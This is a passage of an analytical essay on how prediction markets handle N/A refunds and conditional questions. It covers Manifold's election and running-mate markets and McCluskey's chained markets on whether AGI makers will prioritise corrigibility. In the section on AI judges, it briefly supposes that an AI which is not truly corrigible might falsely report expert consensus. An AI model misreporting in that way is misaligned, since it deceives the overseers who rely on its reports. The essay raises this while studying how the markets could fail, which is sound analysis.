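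Polymarket's criteria sometimes use a fixed payout where Manifold's would use N/A. Struct's *538 favorite when forecast is turned on* is a copy of a Polymarket question about whether Harris or Trump would be ahead when the website FiveThirtyEight switched its election forecast back on. If the forecast was still off at the end of August 2024, the market would pay 50-50. If either candidate left the race, the market would resolve to the other, a rule apparently added because Biden had withdrawn in July.

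A 50-50 payout is final, so people who sold early keep their profits, but it pulls the price toward 0.50. Suppose the forecast has a 20% chance of not returning, and Trump has an 80% chance of being ahead if it does return. The fair price of a Trump share is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. With a refund it would be 0.80, provided the forecast's return had nothing to do with who was ahead, so in this case N/A by rule gives the more informative price.

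A market can also wait for the answer. Polymarket's main market on the presidency was to resolve when the Associated Press, Fox and NBC had all called the election for the same candidate. Fortune (2024) reported on a notice warning traders that they might otherwise have to wait until the inauguration to be paid. Waiting helps when the answer is late, but it would not have added Harris to Manifold's list.

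### Reeves's case against N/A

Reeves considers N/A a last resort, and his essay on Manifold gives five reasons. The most obvious is that N/A throws away people's work, including profits they have already taken, which he says "invariably surprises people". This can be arbitrary. Suppose a trader in the election market had guessed that Biden would withdraw, bet against him at 0.60 a share, and sold at 0.99 after the news. She was right, and her bet did not depend on how Harris would do against Trump, but under the moderators' rule she would still have lost her profit if Harris had won. Another commenter added that N/A makes it harder to write trading bots or to build markets on top of other markets.

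Reeves also argues that N/A weakens traders' incentive to research later markets. If a trader could expect to make Ṁ50 by researching a question, a 40% chance of N/A cuts that to Ṁ30, and she may decide not to bother. So even an N/A that doesn't bias the price can leave it based on less research. Defenders of N/A sometimes say that a prediction market is valuable because people can watch the probability change, and that cancelling it at the end doesn't undo this. Reeves agrees but thinks this ignores the effect on the next market.

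His third reason is that creators can use N/A to cheat. A creator who bets on aliens arriving by Christmas can't lose if he calls for N/A when they don't. Creators can cheat in other ways too, so some limit their own trading instead. Mowshowitz doesn't trade in markets that depend on his judgment until the minute he resolves them. If he does bet in a market, he treats it as fully objective and hands any serious dispute to a neutral third party.

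The fourth reason is that N/A distorts markets that guide the asker's own choice. In the headset example, a low market price prevents the purchase, which cancels the bets of the people who were right.

Reeves thinks it is often fairer to resolve an unclear case to a probability. If a market resolves to 75%, people who bought YES for less than 0.75 generally make money and people who paid more generally lose it. Early forecasters who moved the price in the right direction keep some reward, whereas N/A treats them the same as everyone else. Manifold is more cautious and recommends in its FAQ that creators resolve yes/no markets fully to one side unless they have a good justification for a fraction.

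Resolving to a probability works when the facts are unclear or an event partly happened. It wouldn't have worked for the election market if Harris had won, because the result would have been clear. The fair probability for every listed candidate would have been zero, and linked answers have to sum to 100%.

Reeves allows N/A in three cases: when the question doesn't predict anything, such as "Is Trump good?"; when it was announced in advance in the criteria; and when an error in the criteria makes every possible resolution unfair to some traders. The election market seems to belong to the third case. But Reeves also wants N/A to be equally likely under every answer. Cancelling the market only if Harris won fails this test, though cancelling it whoever won would have passed.

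### Commenters who defend N/A

Some commenters defended N/A for particular kinds of market. Eliza mostly agreed with Reeves, but she said on Manifold that some of her markets could be disrupted by an event with a probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20. She only wants to know whether A or B will happen, and traders on Manifold have trouble pricing very unlikely answers, so she sometimes announces that the market will resolve N/A if the unlikely event happens. Reeves agreed that this is fine as long as the rule doesn't bias the price.

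This defence stops working if the unlikely event becomes likely, as it did in the election market. Suppose that when the market opened, Trump and Biden each had a 48% chance of winning, Harris 2%, and everyone else 2%. A rule cancelling the market if Harris won would have put Trump's price at 0.48 / 0.98, or 49%, which is only a point too high. After Biden's withdrawal, the same rule would have put it at 98%. A creator who plans to ignore an unlikely event should also say what happens if it becomes likely, for example that the market will close and a new one will open.

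Others defended N/A for questions that no longer have a point. On Manifold, a commenter called travis compared two markets. One, about Google adding a chatbot to its search engine, was worded so that both YES and NO were defensible, but people still wanted to know the answer. He would expect traders there to ask for N/A and not get it. The other was about whether the Miami Marlins would beat New York in a baseball game that bad weather then delayed by a day. He would expect N/A there because the delay had made the question moot.

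Another commenter, Primer, had the opposite reaction to both and would strongly prefer N/A for the chatbot question but wouldn't expect it for the baseball game. Someone replied that a day's delay in baseball might change the starting pitchers, so people would be betting partly on the weather, while a market on a delayed football game could stay open. To decide whether the delay matters, a resolver needs to know what the bettors were trying to predict, which is another reason for creators to state a question's purpose.

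A market with an obvious mistake may not need to resolve N/A. A basketball market on Manifold once listed the Washington Wizards as playing in Detroit, when the visiting team was the Golden State Warriors. Traders understood what the creator had meant and bid up the price as the Warriors won, and the market resolved YES without a dispute. Harris's absence from the election market was a bigger problem because no listed name could be read as a mistake for hers, unless people were willing to treat a bet on Biden as a bet on his party.

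Everyone in the discussion seemed to agree that traders should ask about ambiguities before they bet. But if a trader thinks a question is badly mispriced and asks the creator to confirm her reading, everyone else sees the reply too, and somebody faster may take the profit. One commenter's solution was to bet a little on his own reading before asking, and accept the loss if he was wrong.

### How Manifold's rules changed

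Manifold began with almost no enforcement. Creators could resolve their own markets N/A, and an early version of Manifold's FAQ compared the site to a Twitter poll. If a creator resolved a market wrongly, or never resolved it, Manifold at most sent a reminder. It told people to avoid markets run by creators they didn't trust.

An undated guide for moderators on Manifold sets out a fuller procedure. When a market's criteria seem to have been met but nobody is sure how to read them, moderators first try to get the creator to resolve it. They can wait a couple of months if the alternative is N/A, partly because traders can borrow against their positions in the meantime. If the creator doesn't respond, three moderators review the market and resolve it N/A unless all three agree that it leans far enough toward one reading.

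Requiring all three moderators to agree cancels many markets. If each moderator independently has an 80% chance of favouring YES, all three favour YES 51% of the time and NO about 1% of the time. The other 48% of markets resolve N/A, even though two of the three moderators usually favour YES in those cases. Moderators who discuss a case will agree more often. But if one answer is harder to prove than the other, as with an AI's honesty, moderators will split more often when that answer is true, and the price will be biased against it.

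The procedure also leaves a loophole, because a creator who has bet on the losing side of a vague market can stop responding and hope that the moderators disagree. Reeves suggested having the panel resolve to a probability instead, using the market price unless they chose another number. To limit manipulation, the panel could use the price from before anyone knew that the creator had disappeared. Eliza thought a panel would probably be better than the existing policy, but pointed out that traders often see these situations coming, so even an early price might be affected. She also wasn't sure whether moderators were supposed to guess the creator's opinion or give their own.

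In May 2024, two months before Biden withdrew, Manifold announced a plan to offer cash prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) reported that the site would become a "sweepstakes", a legal form that lets people win money without the company counting as a casino. It added that Manifold would have to tighten its rules and ban N/A resolutions because real money was involved.

Reversing trades is much riskier when traders can withdraw cash. With play money, a negative balance after a cancellation is annoying but harmless. If a trader has withdrawn her profit as cash, Manifold may never get it back, but it still has to refund everyone else. Two accomplices could exploit this by trading with each other in a market they expect to be cancelled.

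The announcement upset people who ran conditional markets. One wrote in an Astral Codex Ten comment that he had already promised traders an N/A if his conditions failed, and asked, "What the hell am I going to do?" He used such markets for questions like whether he would enjoy a book if he read it. Manifold had encouraged the format. While Biden was still running, an organiser of Manifold's politics page offered up to Ṁ1,000 for a good pair of markets on what would happen if Biden or Trump won, and up to Ṁ5,000 for a really impressive pair. Each market was to resolve N/A if its candidate lost.

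A reply to the complaint quoted what appears to be Manifold's list of changes. Creators would normally lose the power to resolve N/A, so that people couldn't cash out profits that the site would later have to reclaim. Creators would probably keep that power for the first few minutes of a market to fix typos. For conditional markets, Manifold suggested a market with four linked answers: A and B, B without A, A without B, and neither.

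This substitute works in principle. Traders can compute the conditional probability from the prices, as with a joint market, and every outcome has an answer that resolves YES. A trader who wants a refund if A fails can create one by buying "A and B" plus enough shares of the two answers in which A fails. But she has to trade three answers instead of one and do some arithmetic first. The substitute also did not help conditional markets that were already running.

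As of April 2026, Manifold's FAQ still reserves N/A for moderators and staff. The original reason for the restriction seems to have largely gone, since users cannot turn mana into cash, but creators have not regained the power to resolve markets N/A. In its 2024 list of changes, Manifold promised a dedicated market type for conditional questions, but the FAQ doesn't list one. Creators can use the four answers, or write "resolves N/A if the condition fails" and rely on a moderator to carry it out.

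## McCluskey's markets on corrigible AI: a chain of conditions

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, planned three Manifold markets on AI safety as conditional markets, whereas the election market became conditional by accident. One of his markets depends on another. He posted a draft, asked readers which parts were ambiguous, and announced the finished markets in March 2025.

The markets grew out of McCluskey's interest in corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. A corrigible AI lets its developers switch it off in the middle of a task, even if the task is going well. In Bayesian Investor's *Corrigibility should be an AI's Only Goal*, McCluskey argues that ordinary training methods could probably produce an AGI like this. He thinks AI companies are instead on track to give their systems goals that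 conflict with corrigibility, and that corrigibility fails when they do. The essay mostly rewrites a series of posts by Max Harms, who proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal.

### The three markets

The corrigibility market is titled "Will the company that produces the first AGI prioritize corrigibility?" McCluskey will resolve it when Metaculus resolves its question about the arrival of the first general AI. It resolves YES if the organisation or organisations behind that AI say their safety approach is to make corrigibility their AIs' highest-priority goal. He will try to judge this by whether they followed the "spirit" of Harms's proposal. The AI has to be corrigible to some person or group, but not to its end users.

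The consensus market, "Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?", resolves a year after the Metaculus question. It resolves YES if leading AI researchers and leading AIs say they have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further AI development safe. To decide this, McCluskey will mainly ask three AI systems whether at least 90% of leading AI developers have agreed on such a plan.

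The safe-results market, "Will prioritizing corrigible AI produce safe results?", has almost no criteria of its own. It resolves N/A if the corrigibility market resolves NO or N/A. If the corrigibility market resolves YES, this one resolves a year later to the same answer as the consensus market.

The corrigibility and consensus markets both resolve N/A if nobody has created an AGI that meets the Metaculus criteria by 2050. McCluskey promises not to trade in any of the three markets.

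The published criteria in Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase* match the draft almost word for word. The only real change is that McCluskey removed a note asking readers whether he should resolve early if the answer looked like a clear YES. With early resolution, an agreement that lasted a month could have been enough for YES, while NO would have required a whole year without one. Under the published criteria, he checks once, at the end of the year.

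By late October 2025 the consensus market stood at 35%. Only ten people had traded in it, for a total of Ṁ965, and McCluskey had added no clarifications. When he announced the markets, he had asked his readers for more trading and said he would create other markets if trading increased.

### How N/A accumulates

Suppose there is a 90% chance of AGI by 2050 and, if it comes, a 10% chance that its maker puts corrigibility first. The safe-results market then pays out in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of cases and refunds everyone in the other 91%. These numbers are illustrative, as are the chances of consensus used below, which are 50% if the maker puts corrigibility first and 33% if it doesn't. With these numbers, the consensus market's fair price is 35%, the same as its actual price.

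| AGI by 2050? | Corrigibility first? | Consensus a year later? | Corrigibility market | Consensus market | Safe-results market | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | N/A | N/A | N/A | 10% |
| Yes | No | No | NO | NO | N/A | 54% |
| Yes | No | Yes | NO | YES | N/A | 27% |
| Yes | Yes | No | YES | NO | NO | 4.5% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | YES | YES | YES | 4.5% |

Each condition in a chain multiplies the chance of a payout by another fraction, so adding one with a 50% chance would reduce it from 9% to 4.5%. Even 10% for corrigibility may be too high, since Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Harms, says that no AI company is working on Harms's approach. If the chance is 2%, the safe-results market would pay out less than 2% of the time.

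McCluskey didn't open a market on whether consensus would follow if the maker did *not* put corrigibility first, but the answer can be worked out from the other prices. Let a be the price of the corrigibility market, b the price of the consensus market and s the price of the safe-results market. If n is the missing probability, then

b = a × s + (1 − a) × n, so n = (b − a × s) / (1 − a).

With the numbers above, n = (0.35 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 0.33. Consensus would be 17 percentage points more likely with corrigibility than without it, though this could simply be because careful companies are more likely both to choose corrigibility and to agree with each other.

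The value of n barely depends on the safe-results price, s. It stays between 0.28 and 0.39 for any s between 0 and 1. So nearly all the information the chain can provide about corrigibility comes from the safe-results price, and people have the least reason to trade in that market.

A single market with five linked answers, one for each row of the table, would avoid N/A altogether. But traders would have to price two answers at around 4.5% each, and small errors in those prices would significantly distort the ratio between them, which is the figure that matters. Another option is to ask an AI forecaster, which leaves no bets to refund if the condition fails. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions, about a year before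 the post, they did significantly worse and seemed not to fully understand the idea. The experts interviewed for the post expected gradual improvement.

### Borrowing Metaculus's definition of AGI

All three markets depend on a Metaculus question that opened in 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, a market that copies it, gives the criteria. A single AI system must be able to do four things:

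- pass a two-hour Turing test, using text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to unmask it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given a suitable robot body;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam-style questions;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

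The system also has to be unified, so that it can, for example, describe its progress while it builds the car. A developer can't just combine four specialised programs.

Shortly before McCluskey wrote his draft, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020) had a median forecast of April 2030. In a 2026 listing, the median was November 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. A 90% chance by 2050 is therefore plausible.

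McCluskey borrowed the question because Metaculus had already put a lot of thought into which AI questions people can resolve. He considered using the start of recursive self-improvement, when AI systems develop better AI systems, but he expects that to happen gradually and doubts that companies would tell him how much of the progress came from AI. He would have preferred to use the date when AIs do most of the work of preventing AI from killing everyone, but he thought that would be too hard to determine objectively. He also liked the option of waiting until an AI company replaces its chief executive with an AI, but the law will probably require a human to stay nominally in charge for years, which would hide the change.

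His choice seems reasonable, but the Metaculus question could resolve too early or too late for his purposes. It would resolve too early if the system passed all four tests but couldn't do much independent work. Longterm Wiki notes that such a system might still be unable to replace human workers. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, seven traders put a 76% chance on the winning system falling short of what the market's creator would call AGI. If the question did resolve too early, experts might easily agree on a plan for the next year's AI, because it wouldn't be very dangerous.

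The criterion would be met too late if an AI could do almost any intellectual work but was clumsy at assembling a model car. Judges might also identify an otherwise excellent system as an AI by asking it for something its developer has told it to refuse. McCluskey might then examine the safety approach of a company other than the one that first built a dangerous AI.

Relying on the Metaculus question also leaves some details unclear. The criteria for the consensus market cover what happens if that question resolves "as YES", but it resolves to a date. McCluskey's intent is obvious, though it's less clear when his year begins. Metaculus dates AGI to the first public description of the system, even if it accepts the system only later. If a committee took eight months to decide, a year after the question "is resolved" could mean 12 or 20 months after the announcement. McCluskey also doesn't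 say what he will do if Metaculus annuls its question or shuts down before 2050.

Markets can also be chained more loosely. In November 2025 a moderator tied Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027* to another market on the year in which AGI will arrive. If the other market resolves NO for 2026 and every earlier year, the first market also resolves NO. If the other market resolves YES, the resolver looks at the details before deciding how to resolve the first. McCluskey could have used the Metaculus question in the same way, as a minimum requirement, and kept the right to reject a system that was too weak. Traders would then have had to guess his standards as well as Metaculus's.

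### Taking the company's word for it

The corrigibility market resolves based on how a developer describes its own safety approach. This keeps the question answerable, since nobody knows how to look inside an AI and confirm that it is corrigible, but a developer's sincere description can still be wrong. In *0. CAST*, Harms says there is some chance that ordinary training would produce an AI that becomes more corrigible over time, as long as its developers understand corrigibility and want it. A company that misunderstood corrigibility could still describe its approach in a way that resolves the market YES.

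McCluskey can reject a description like that by appealing to the "spirit" of Harms's proposal, but this creates a different ambiguity. Harms wants an AI that has no values of its own and defers entirely to its operators. The market requires only that corrigibility rank above the AI's other goals. Suppose a company trains its AI to be corrigible first, honest second and kind third. That satisfies the criteria as written but not the proposal behind them, and McCluskey himself warns in his essay that corrigibility fails when an AI has goals that conflict with it. He doesn't say whether the wording or the spirit would decide such a case, though it is easy to imagine and would have been worth settling in advance.

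A developer might also keep its methods secret. The title refers to a company, but the criteria cover any organisation, and forecasters on Metaculus gave an 11% chance that the group behind the first AGI will be part of a government project. If such a project disclosed nothing, the market would presumably resolve NO even if the AI were corrigible, and the safe-results market would be cancelled.

McCluskey is supposed to settle the corrigibility market a year before the other two, which is a strength of the design. If AI development then goes badly, he can't rescue his theory by deciding that the AI was never properly corrigible and refunding everyone. The condition about getting "left behind" had no such protection. But the protection works only if he rules promptly and doesn't revise his ruling later.

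McCluskey's promise not to trade, like Mowshowitz's similar policy, removes the most obvious conflict of interest, and he gives up little by making it. He still has an intellectual stake, because he has argued in public that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, but traders know this and can allow for it. He names no replacement, so traders have less guidance on how the markets would resolve if he is no longer around in 2050 to interpret the spirit of a series of blog posts.

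### Agreement as a measure of safety

The safe-results market resolves on whether experts agree about a plan, though a trader who read only the title would think she was betting on whether corrigible AI turned out to be safe. The market would resolve NO if the AI behaved perfectly for a year while experts argued about what to do next, and YES if they all agreed on a plan that later failed.

Using agreement is still a decent option because a quiet year after AGI proves little. The dangerous systems may come later, and a well-informed consensus at least takes the future into account. *Competition*, a LessWrong post on whether AI researchers will come to share concerns about safety, argues that any realistic safety plan needs some consensus among prestigious researchers, because executives won't pay for safer methods unless they believe in the risk, and governments will probably defer to experts.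 But that consensus is about whether a risk is real, and the post treats whether the researchers are right as a separate question. So a lack of agreement might be a stronger reason to worry than agreement would be to relax.

Under McCluskey's prompt, a plan counts as safe only if at least two thirds of well-informed people think its benefits substantially outweigh its risks. There must also be little reason to expect that delaying AI for more safety research would lower the chance of disaster. This second requirement means that if every leading company agreed to stop for five years because they all thought the delay would help, the market would presumably resolve NO, although many people would consider that the safest result.

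The plan also has to be about as specific as the Manhattan Project was a year before Hiroshima, the Apollo programme two years before the moon landing, the software in Waymo's driverless cars around 2020, or Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme, in May 2020. These comparisons are much more helpful than the word "clear" alone. But no Covid vaccine had completed its trials in May 2020, so a plan can meet this standard before anyone knows whether it will work.

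The 90% threshold is harder to apply because McCluskey doesn't define a "leading AI developer". If he means companies and there are fewer than ten of them, a single holdout can block a YES. If he means individual researchers, somebody has to count thousands of opinions. Manifold's *In which year will a majority of AI researchers concur that a* sets a threshold of 51% and counts only active, published researchers. *Long list of AI questions* defines a leading lab as one that has, within the past two years, trained a model using at least a hundredth of the computation of the largest training run up to that time. With either definition, traders would have known whose agreement counts.

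McCluskey could have used a more direct measure, such as a population count. Metaculus has a question on how many biological humans will be alive five years after AGI, with a median forecast of 8.79 billion. His prompt defines safety in terms of large-scale death, which a count would detect. A count would miss a danger that hadn't yet caused any deaths, so he might reasonably have preferred expert opinion. He could still have mentioned that in the title. Manifold's *Is slowing down AGI good for AI safety* also settles a safety question by opinion, in this case a poll of Manifold users, but its title includes the words "resolves to poll".

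### Three AI judges

McCluskey will choose his three AI systems when the time comes, based on how fair they seem and whether they have access to recent news. In March 2025 he would have chosen Perplexity (an AI search service) running Claude, Perplexity running GPT-4.5, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. In his prompt, he tells the systems to interpret it as people would have in March 2025, so that a later change in the meaning of "safety" doesn't change the question.

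Publishing the prompt has a clear advantage over appointing a panel of experts, because anyone can run the prompt today and see what sort of answer it gives. Using an AI system is also easier than recruiting experts. *Long list of AI questions* leaves many of its subjective questions to a human "resolution council", but notes that this requires a council willing to do the work.

McCluskey doesn't say what happens if the three systems disagree. Suppose the majority decides and each system has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But two of the systems he named would have used the same search service. If misleading articles from that service always caused both to err together, they would outvote the third, and the majority would be wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single system.

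AI judges also depend on what has been published. A company's private doubts about a safety plan may never be published, unlike the drug approvals and court filings that Bosse and colleagues' agents handled well. An AI judge would find plenty of public statements supporting the plan and might report a consensus that doesn't exist.

The prompt asks for an answer that reflects the beliefs of AIs as well as humans, and a year after AGI, the AIs judging the market may be closely related to the system whose safety is in question. An AI that wasn't really corrigible might find it useful to report that everyone was satisfied, which would make false YES answers most likely in the cases where things had gone wrong.

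McCluskey has two safeguards. He will read what human experts are saying, to check that the AIs have summarised them accurately. He also expects a YES to come with falling forecasts of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The first check is probably more useful, because traders have trouble betting on a catastrophe they might not survive, and forecasts of doom could also fall because AI progress had stalled. The checks mean that McCluskey makes the final decision and treats the AI systems' output as advice.

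### A catastrophe before the year is over

None of the criteria cover an AI-caused disaster between the arrival of AGI and the resolution date. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to resolve the markets or collect winnings. If most people survived, the consensus market would probably resolve NO, because experts who had just seen a disaster would be unlikely to agree that further development was safe.

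However, a disaster could frighten the surviving developers into agreeing to a strict and detailed plan within months, as accidents in other industries have sometimes led to new safety rules. The consensus market would then correctly resolve YES. If the AI that caused the disaster came from a company that had put corrigibility first, the safe-results market would also resolve YES as a result, and Manifold would record that prioritising corrigible AI had produced safe results.

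An AI that couldn't yet assemble the model car could also cause a disaster before the Metaculus question resolves. If governments responded by banning further development until 2050, all three markets would resolve N/A.

Disasters that prevent a resolution also push prices up. Suppose a company has put corrigibility first and the true chance of consensus is 50%. If a catastrophe keeps the safe-results market from resolving in a fifth of the cases where it should resolve NO, the fair price rises to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.40), or about 56%. McCluskey could have prevented the strangest of these results by adding that the consensus and safe-results markets resolve NO if AI kills more than, say, a million people before the year ends.

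## The Harris running-mate market: prices on conditions unlikely to be met

McCluskey's safe-results market will probably refund everyone, but his markets have attracted too few traders to show how much this distorts prices. A Manifold market from the summer of 2024 is better documented. After Biden withdrew, it asked whether Kamala Harris would win the election with each possible running mate. Each name worked as a separate conditional market. If Harris passed someone over, every bet on that person's answer resolved N/A, so traders knew that all the answers but one would end in refunds.

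People cited the market anyway because the question mattered. The columnist Matt Yglesias used it on Twitter to argue that Harris should spend more time courting Republicans who disliked Trump, though according to the market's creator, Yglesias told people to take it "seriously but not literally".

### What Ṁ140 bought

The LessWrong post *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* describes a trade on the answer for Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan. Somebody had pushed her price down to 38% when traders gave Harris a 44% chance overall. The author, irritated by the market's popularity, spent Ṁ140, worth 14 to 20 cents, to raise it to 44%. The author expected a refund of all but about Ṁ3, or less than half a cent, because Harris was very unlikely to pick Whitmer.

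Manifold's politics newsletter then gave Whitmer four paragraphs and cited her price as evidence that she was a viable candidate. When the newsletter came out, the same Ṁ140 was still holding the price up, and selling the shares would have sent it back below 40%. The 44% contained no information about Whitmer because the author had copied it from Harris's overall chances, a sensible guess about a running mate when there is nothing better to go on.

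The newsletter's writer replied on LessWrong that the author was "totally right" and that using the price this way had been "sloppy". The writer had already believed that a Harris–Whitmer ticket would have about those odds and might have written the section without the market, but cited the price because it happened to match that belief. The newsletter had included a disclaimer, which the writer now considered too weak.

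The author wasn't campaigning for Whitmer, but a campaigner could also have bought that publicity for half a cent. In a later review of the post, the author called such cheap manipulation a potentially fatal flaw in futarchy, a proposal to make decisions by comparing the prices of conditional markets.

### The smallest error worth correcting

Let c be the chance that the condition holds and e the size of the error in the price. On average, a trader who corrects the error earns c × e per share, as in the profit formula for a conditional share. Suppose she also pays a fee of f per share and loses it whether or not the condition holds. Her expected profit is then

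c × e − f,

which is positive only if e is greater than f / c. She will push the price toward what she believes until the remaining error is f / c, and then stop.

CoinDesk's *Harris Likely to Pick Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro for Veep, Prediction Markets Say* (2024) gives realistic values of c for the two favourites. The day before Harris announced her choice, Polymarket traders gave Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, a 68% chance and Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, 23%. With a fee of one percentage point per share, the break-even errors are:

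| Chance the condition holds (c) | Smallest error worth correcting |
|---|---|
| 68% (Shapiro) | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 2 points |
| 23% (Walz) | 4.3 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 2% | 50 points |

At an average price of 41%, the Ṁ140 Whitmer trade bought about 340 shares, so the Ṁ3 loss was about 0.9 points per share. If Whitmer had a 2% chance of selection and 44% was the right price for her, the trade would have earned about Ṁ0.20 on average before subtracting the Ṁ3, so it made sense only as a public service.

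One commenter pointed out that Batman's price can be anything, because everyone knows Harris won't choose him. The commenter then imagined the Joker as a real person whom all of Harris's potential voters hate. Harris would almost certainly lose with him as her running mate, so she would never pick him, and traders who bet on her losing would only get a refund. Traders therefore have the least reason to price the worst candidates correctly.

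Many opinions about running mates are also comparative. A trader may be confident that Harris would do better with Shapiro than with Walz without knowing whether either price is wrong. In the comments under Bolton Bailey's Manifold post *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), Bailey describes a trade for this situation. The trader bets that Harris would win with Shapiro and lose with Walz, sizing each bet in inverse proportion to that man's chance of selection. If the selection prices are right, the trader profits on average whenever the true gap between Harris's chances with the two men is wider than the gap in their prices.

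But she pays fees on both bets. One share's worth of exposure to the gap takes about 1.5 shares on Shapiro and 4.3 on Walz, so a fee of one point per share comes to 5.8 points. The gap between the two leading candidates could be wrong by almost 6 points before anyone could profit by correcting it. The LessWrong post cites an analysis by the forecaster Nate Silver, who thought it implausible that the choice between them would change Harris's chances by 13 points. If the real difference was only a few points, traders had no reason to make the prices reflect it.

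Errors larger than f / c can also survive if nobody looks for them. In Manifold's *If X is Harris' VP pick in the 2024 election*, Harris's chance of winning Pennsylvania was priced at 75% with Shapiro and 56% with anyone else. The gap might reflect a home-state advantage, although the market's description quotes Vox as saying that most studies had found no such advantage. Only nine people had traded, which might also explain the gap.

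A newer market for 2028 has the same weakness. Manifold's *If nominated, which Democratic candidate will win the 2028 U.S. presidential election?* lists 13 people and resolves N/A for everyone the party doesn't nominate. Eight of them were priced between 57% and 59%, and three at exactly 50%, which is probably the starting price. Andy Beshear was one of those three. With a one-point fee, a trader who thought he belonged at 58% could expect to profit from raising his price to that level only if his chance of being nominated was above 12.5%.

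### Fees and waiting

The rule f / c applies only if the trader loses the fee when the market resolves N/A. If Manifold returned the fee, she would pay it only when the condition held. Her expected profit would then be c × (e − f), so any error above f would be worth correcting, however unlikely the condition.

The LessWrong post claimed in 2024 that Manifold kept its own share of the fees after an N/A. The running-mate market's creator replied that he didn't know. In its current FAQ, Manifold promises to return traders' mana after an N/A but doesn't mention fees, so it is unclear whether it still keeps its share.

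Manifold's fee in 2024 was about 3.5% of the stake for a trade at 50%, according to a frequent trader who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as "Manifold user". A fee of that size could distort a price by at most 1.8 points in either direction, which matters little in an ordinary market. In a conditional market where traders lost the whole fee on N/A, the distortion could be about 18 points for a condition with a 10% chance. The Whitmer trade lost a smaller percentage of its stake, perhaps because Manifold kept only part of the fee.

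Even without fees, a trader gives up what she could have earned on her stake elsewhere by the time the market resolves. She loses this amount, w, whether or not the condition holds, so the break-even error becomes (f + w) / c. The wait was only about a month for most of the running-mate answers, but it can be a decade for AI markets.

Manifold's loans offset some of this. Users can claim a free loan each day worth 1–3% of the value of their positions, and paying subscribers can borrow more at 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year. However, a market qualifies only if it has more than ten traders, so McCluskey's consensus market, which had ten, would have been one short. A Manifold user thought an earlier loan scheme hid the cost of waiting by letting people borrow too much.

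### How far the criticism reaches

The LessWrong post concludes that people should "almost never" take conditional markets seriously. Several commenters thought this went too far. One gave the example of two markets on border crossings, one conditional on the Republicans winning the presidency and the other on the Democrats winning. Each condition has roughly a 50% chance, so a one-point fee makes only errors of up to about two points unprofitable to correct, and a larger difference between the two prices is still informative. The newsletter's writer suggested trusting conditional markets mainly when the condition has more than a 25% chance and isn't too closely tied to other causes of the outcome. At 25%, the same fee makes errors of up to four points unprofitable to correct.

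The market's creator was more positive. He had also spent mana correcting silly prices, and he thought the results were mostly sensible. He conceded that the market was partly a popularity contest, but he thought one where voting costs mana was better than the usual kind. That is reasonable, but the sensible prices depended on a few people being willing to lose mana, and readers can't tell which prices those people corrected.

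Some commenters blamed play money. They argued that traders would pay more attention with real money at stake, and wouldn't have forgotten a Manifold market on whether Trump would be president on 1 January 2026, which the post's author found 10 points above comparable election markets. But real money makes the problem with conditional markets worse if the site keeps its fees when a market resolves N/A, because a trader who corrects the price of a candidate with no real chance then loses the fees.

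Metaculus avoids part of the problem because its forecasters don't put up a stake, so they have nothing locked up and lose no fees. They do spend time, though, and a forecast on an unlikely condition will probably never be scored. One commenter argued that long-shot questions on Metaculus could therefore go wrong in the same way. Another replied that forecasting such a question takes about a minute and that people there are used to giving their honest opinion. The second commenter had seen bad incentives cause significant trouble only on questions with fewer than about ten forecasters, and rarely even then.

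### Dividing one price by another

The most popular fix in the comments was to drop N/A and use two markets, one on Harris choosing Whitmer and one on Harris choosing Whitmer and winning, then divide the second price by the first. A market on who would be the next vice president was already roughly equivalent to the second, since a running mate normally takes office only if the ticket wins.

Small errors in these prices become large errors in the answer when the condition is unlikely. Suppose the true conditional probability is 50%, and compare a condition with a 50% chance to one with a 4% chance:

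| Error in the prices | Result if the condition is at 50% | Result if the condition is at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 / 50 = 50% | 2 / 4 = 50% |
| Joint price one point too high | 26 / 50 = 52% | 3 / 4 = 75% |
| Joint price one point too low | 24 / 50 = 48% | 1 / 4 = 25% |
| Condition's price one point too high | 25 / 51 = 49% | 2 / 5 = 40% |
| Condition's price one point too low | 25 / 49 = 51% | 2 / 3 = 67% |

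An error in the joint price becomes 1 / c times as large in the conditional probability, just as the fee did in the conditional market. If a fee of f stops people from correcting an error of the same size in the joint price, the conditional probability can again be wrong by f / c.

Betting against an unlikely pair of events also ties up a lot of money. One trader gave the example of Mark Kelly, a senator from Arizona. Suppose the joint market puts a Harris victory with Kelly at 4%, but a trader thinks choosing Kelly would halve Harris's chances, so the right price is 2%. The trader has to pay 0.96 for a NO share worth 0.98, a return of about 2% over several months, and will probably put the mana elsewhere. If Kelly has an 8% chance of selection, a conditional market would offer the same expected gain of 0.02 per share for a stake of only 0.50.

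Another commenter remembered a similar problem on the British betting exchange Betfair in 2016. The commenter had looked at each candidate's chance of winning the presidency if nominated, presumably by dividing one market's price by another's. For candidates with less than about a 10% chance of the nomination, the results were scattered from 0 to 100%, and the commenter recommends ignoring conditional probabilities for such candidates. This is one person's recollection, without supporting data. If it is right, even heavily traded real-money markets have this problem.

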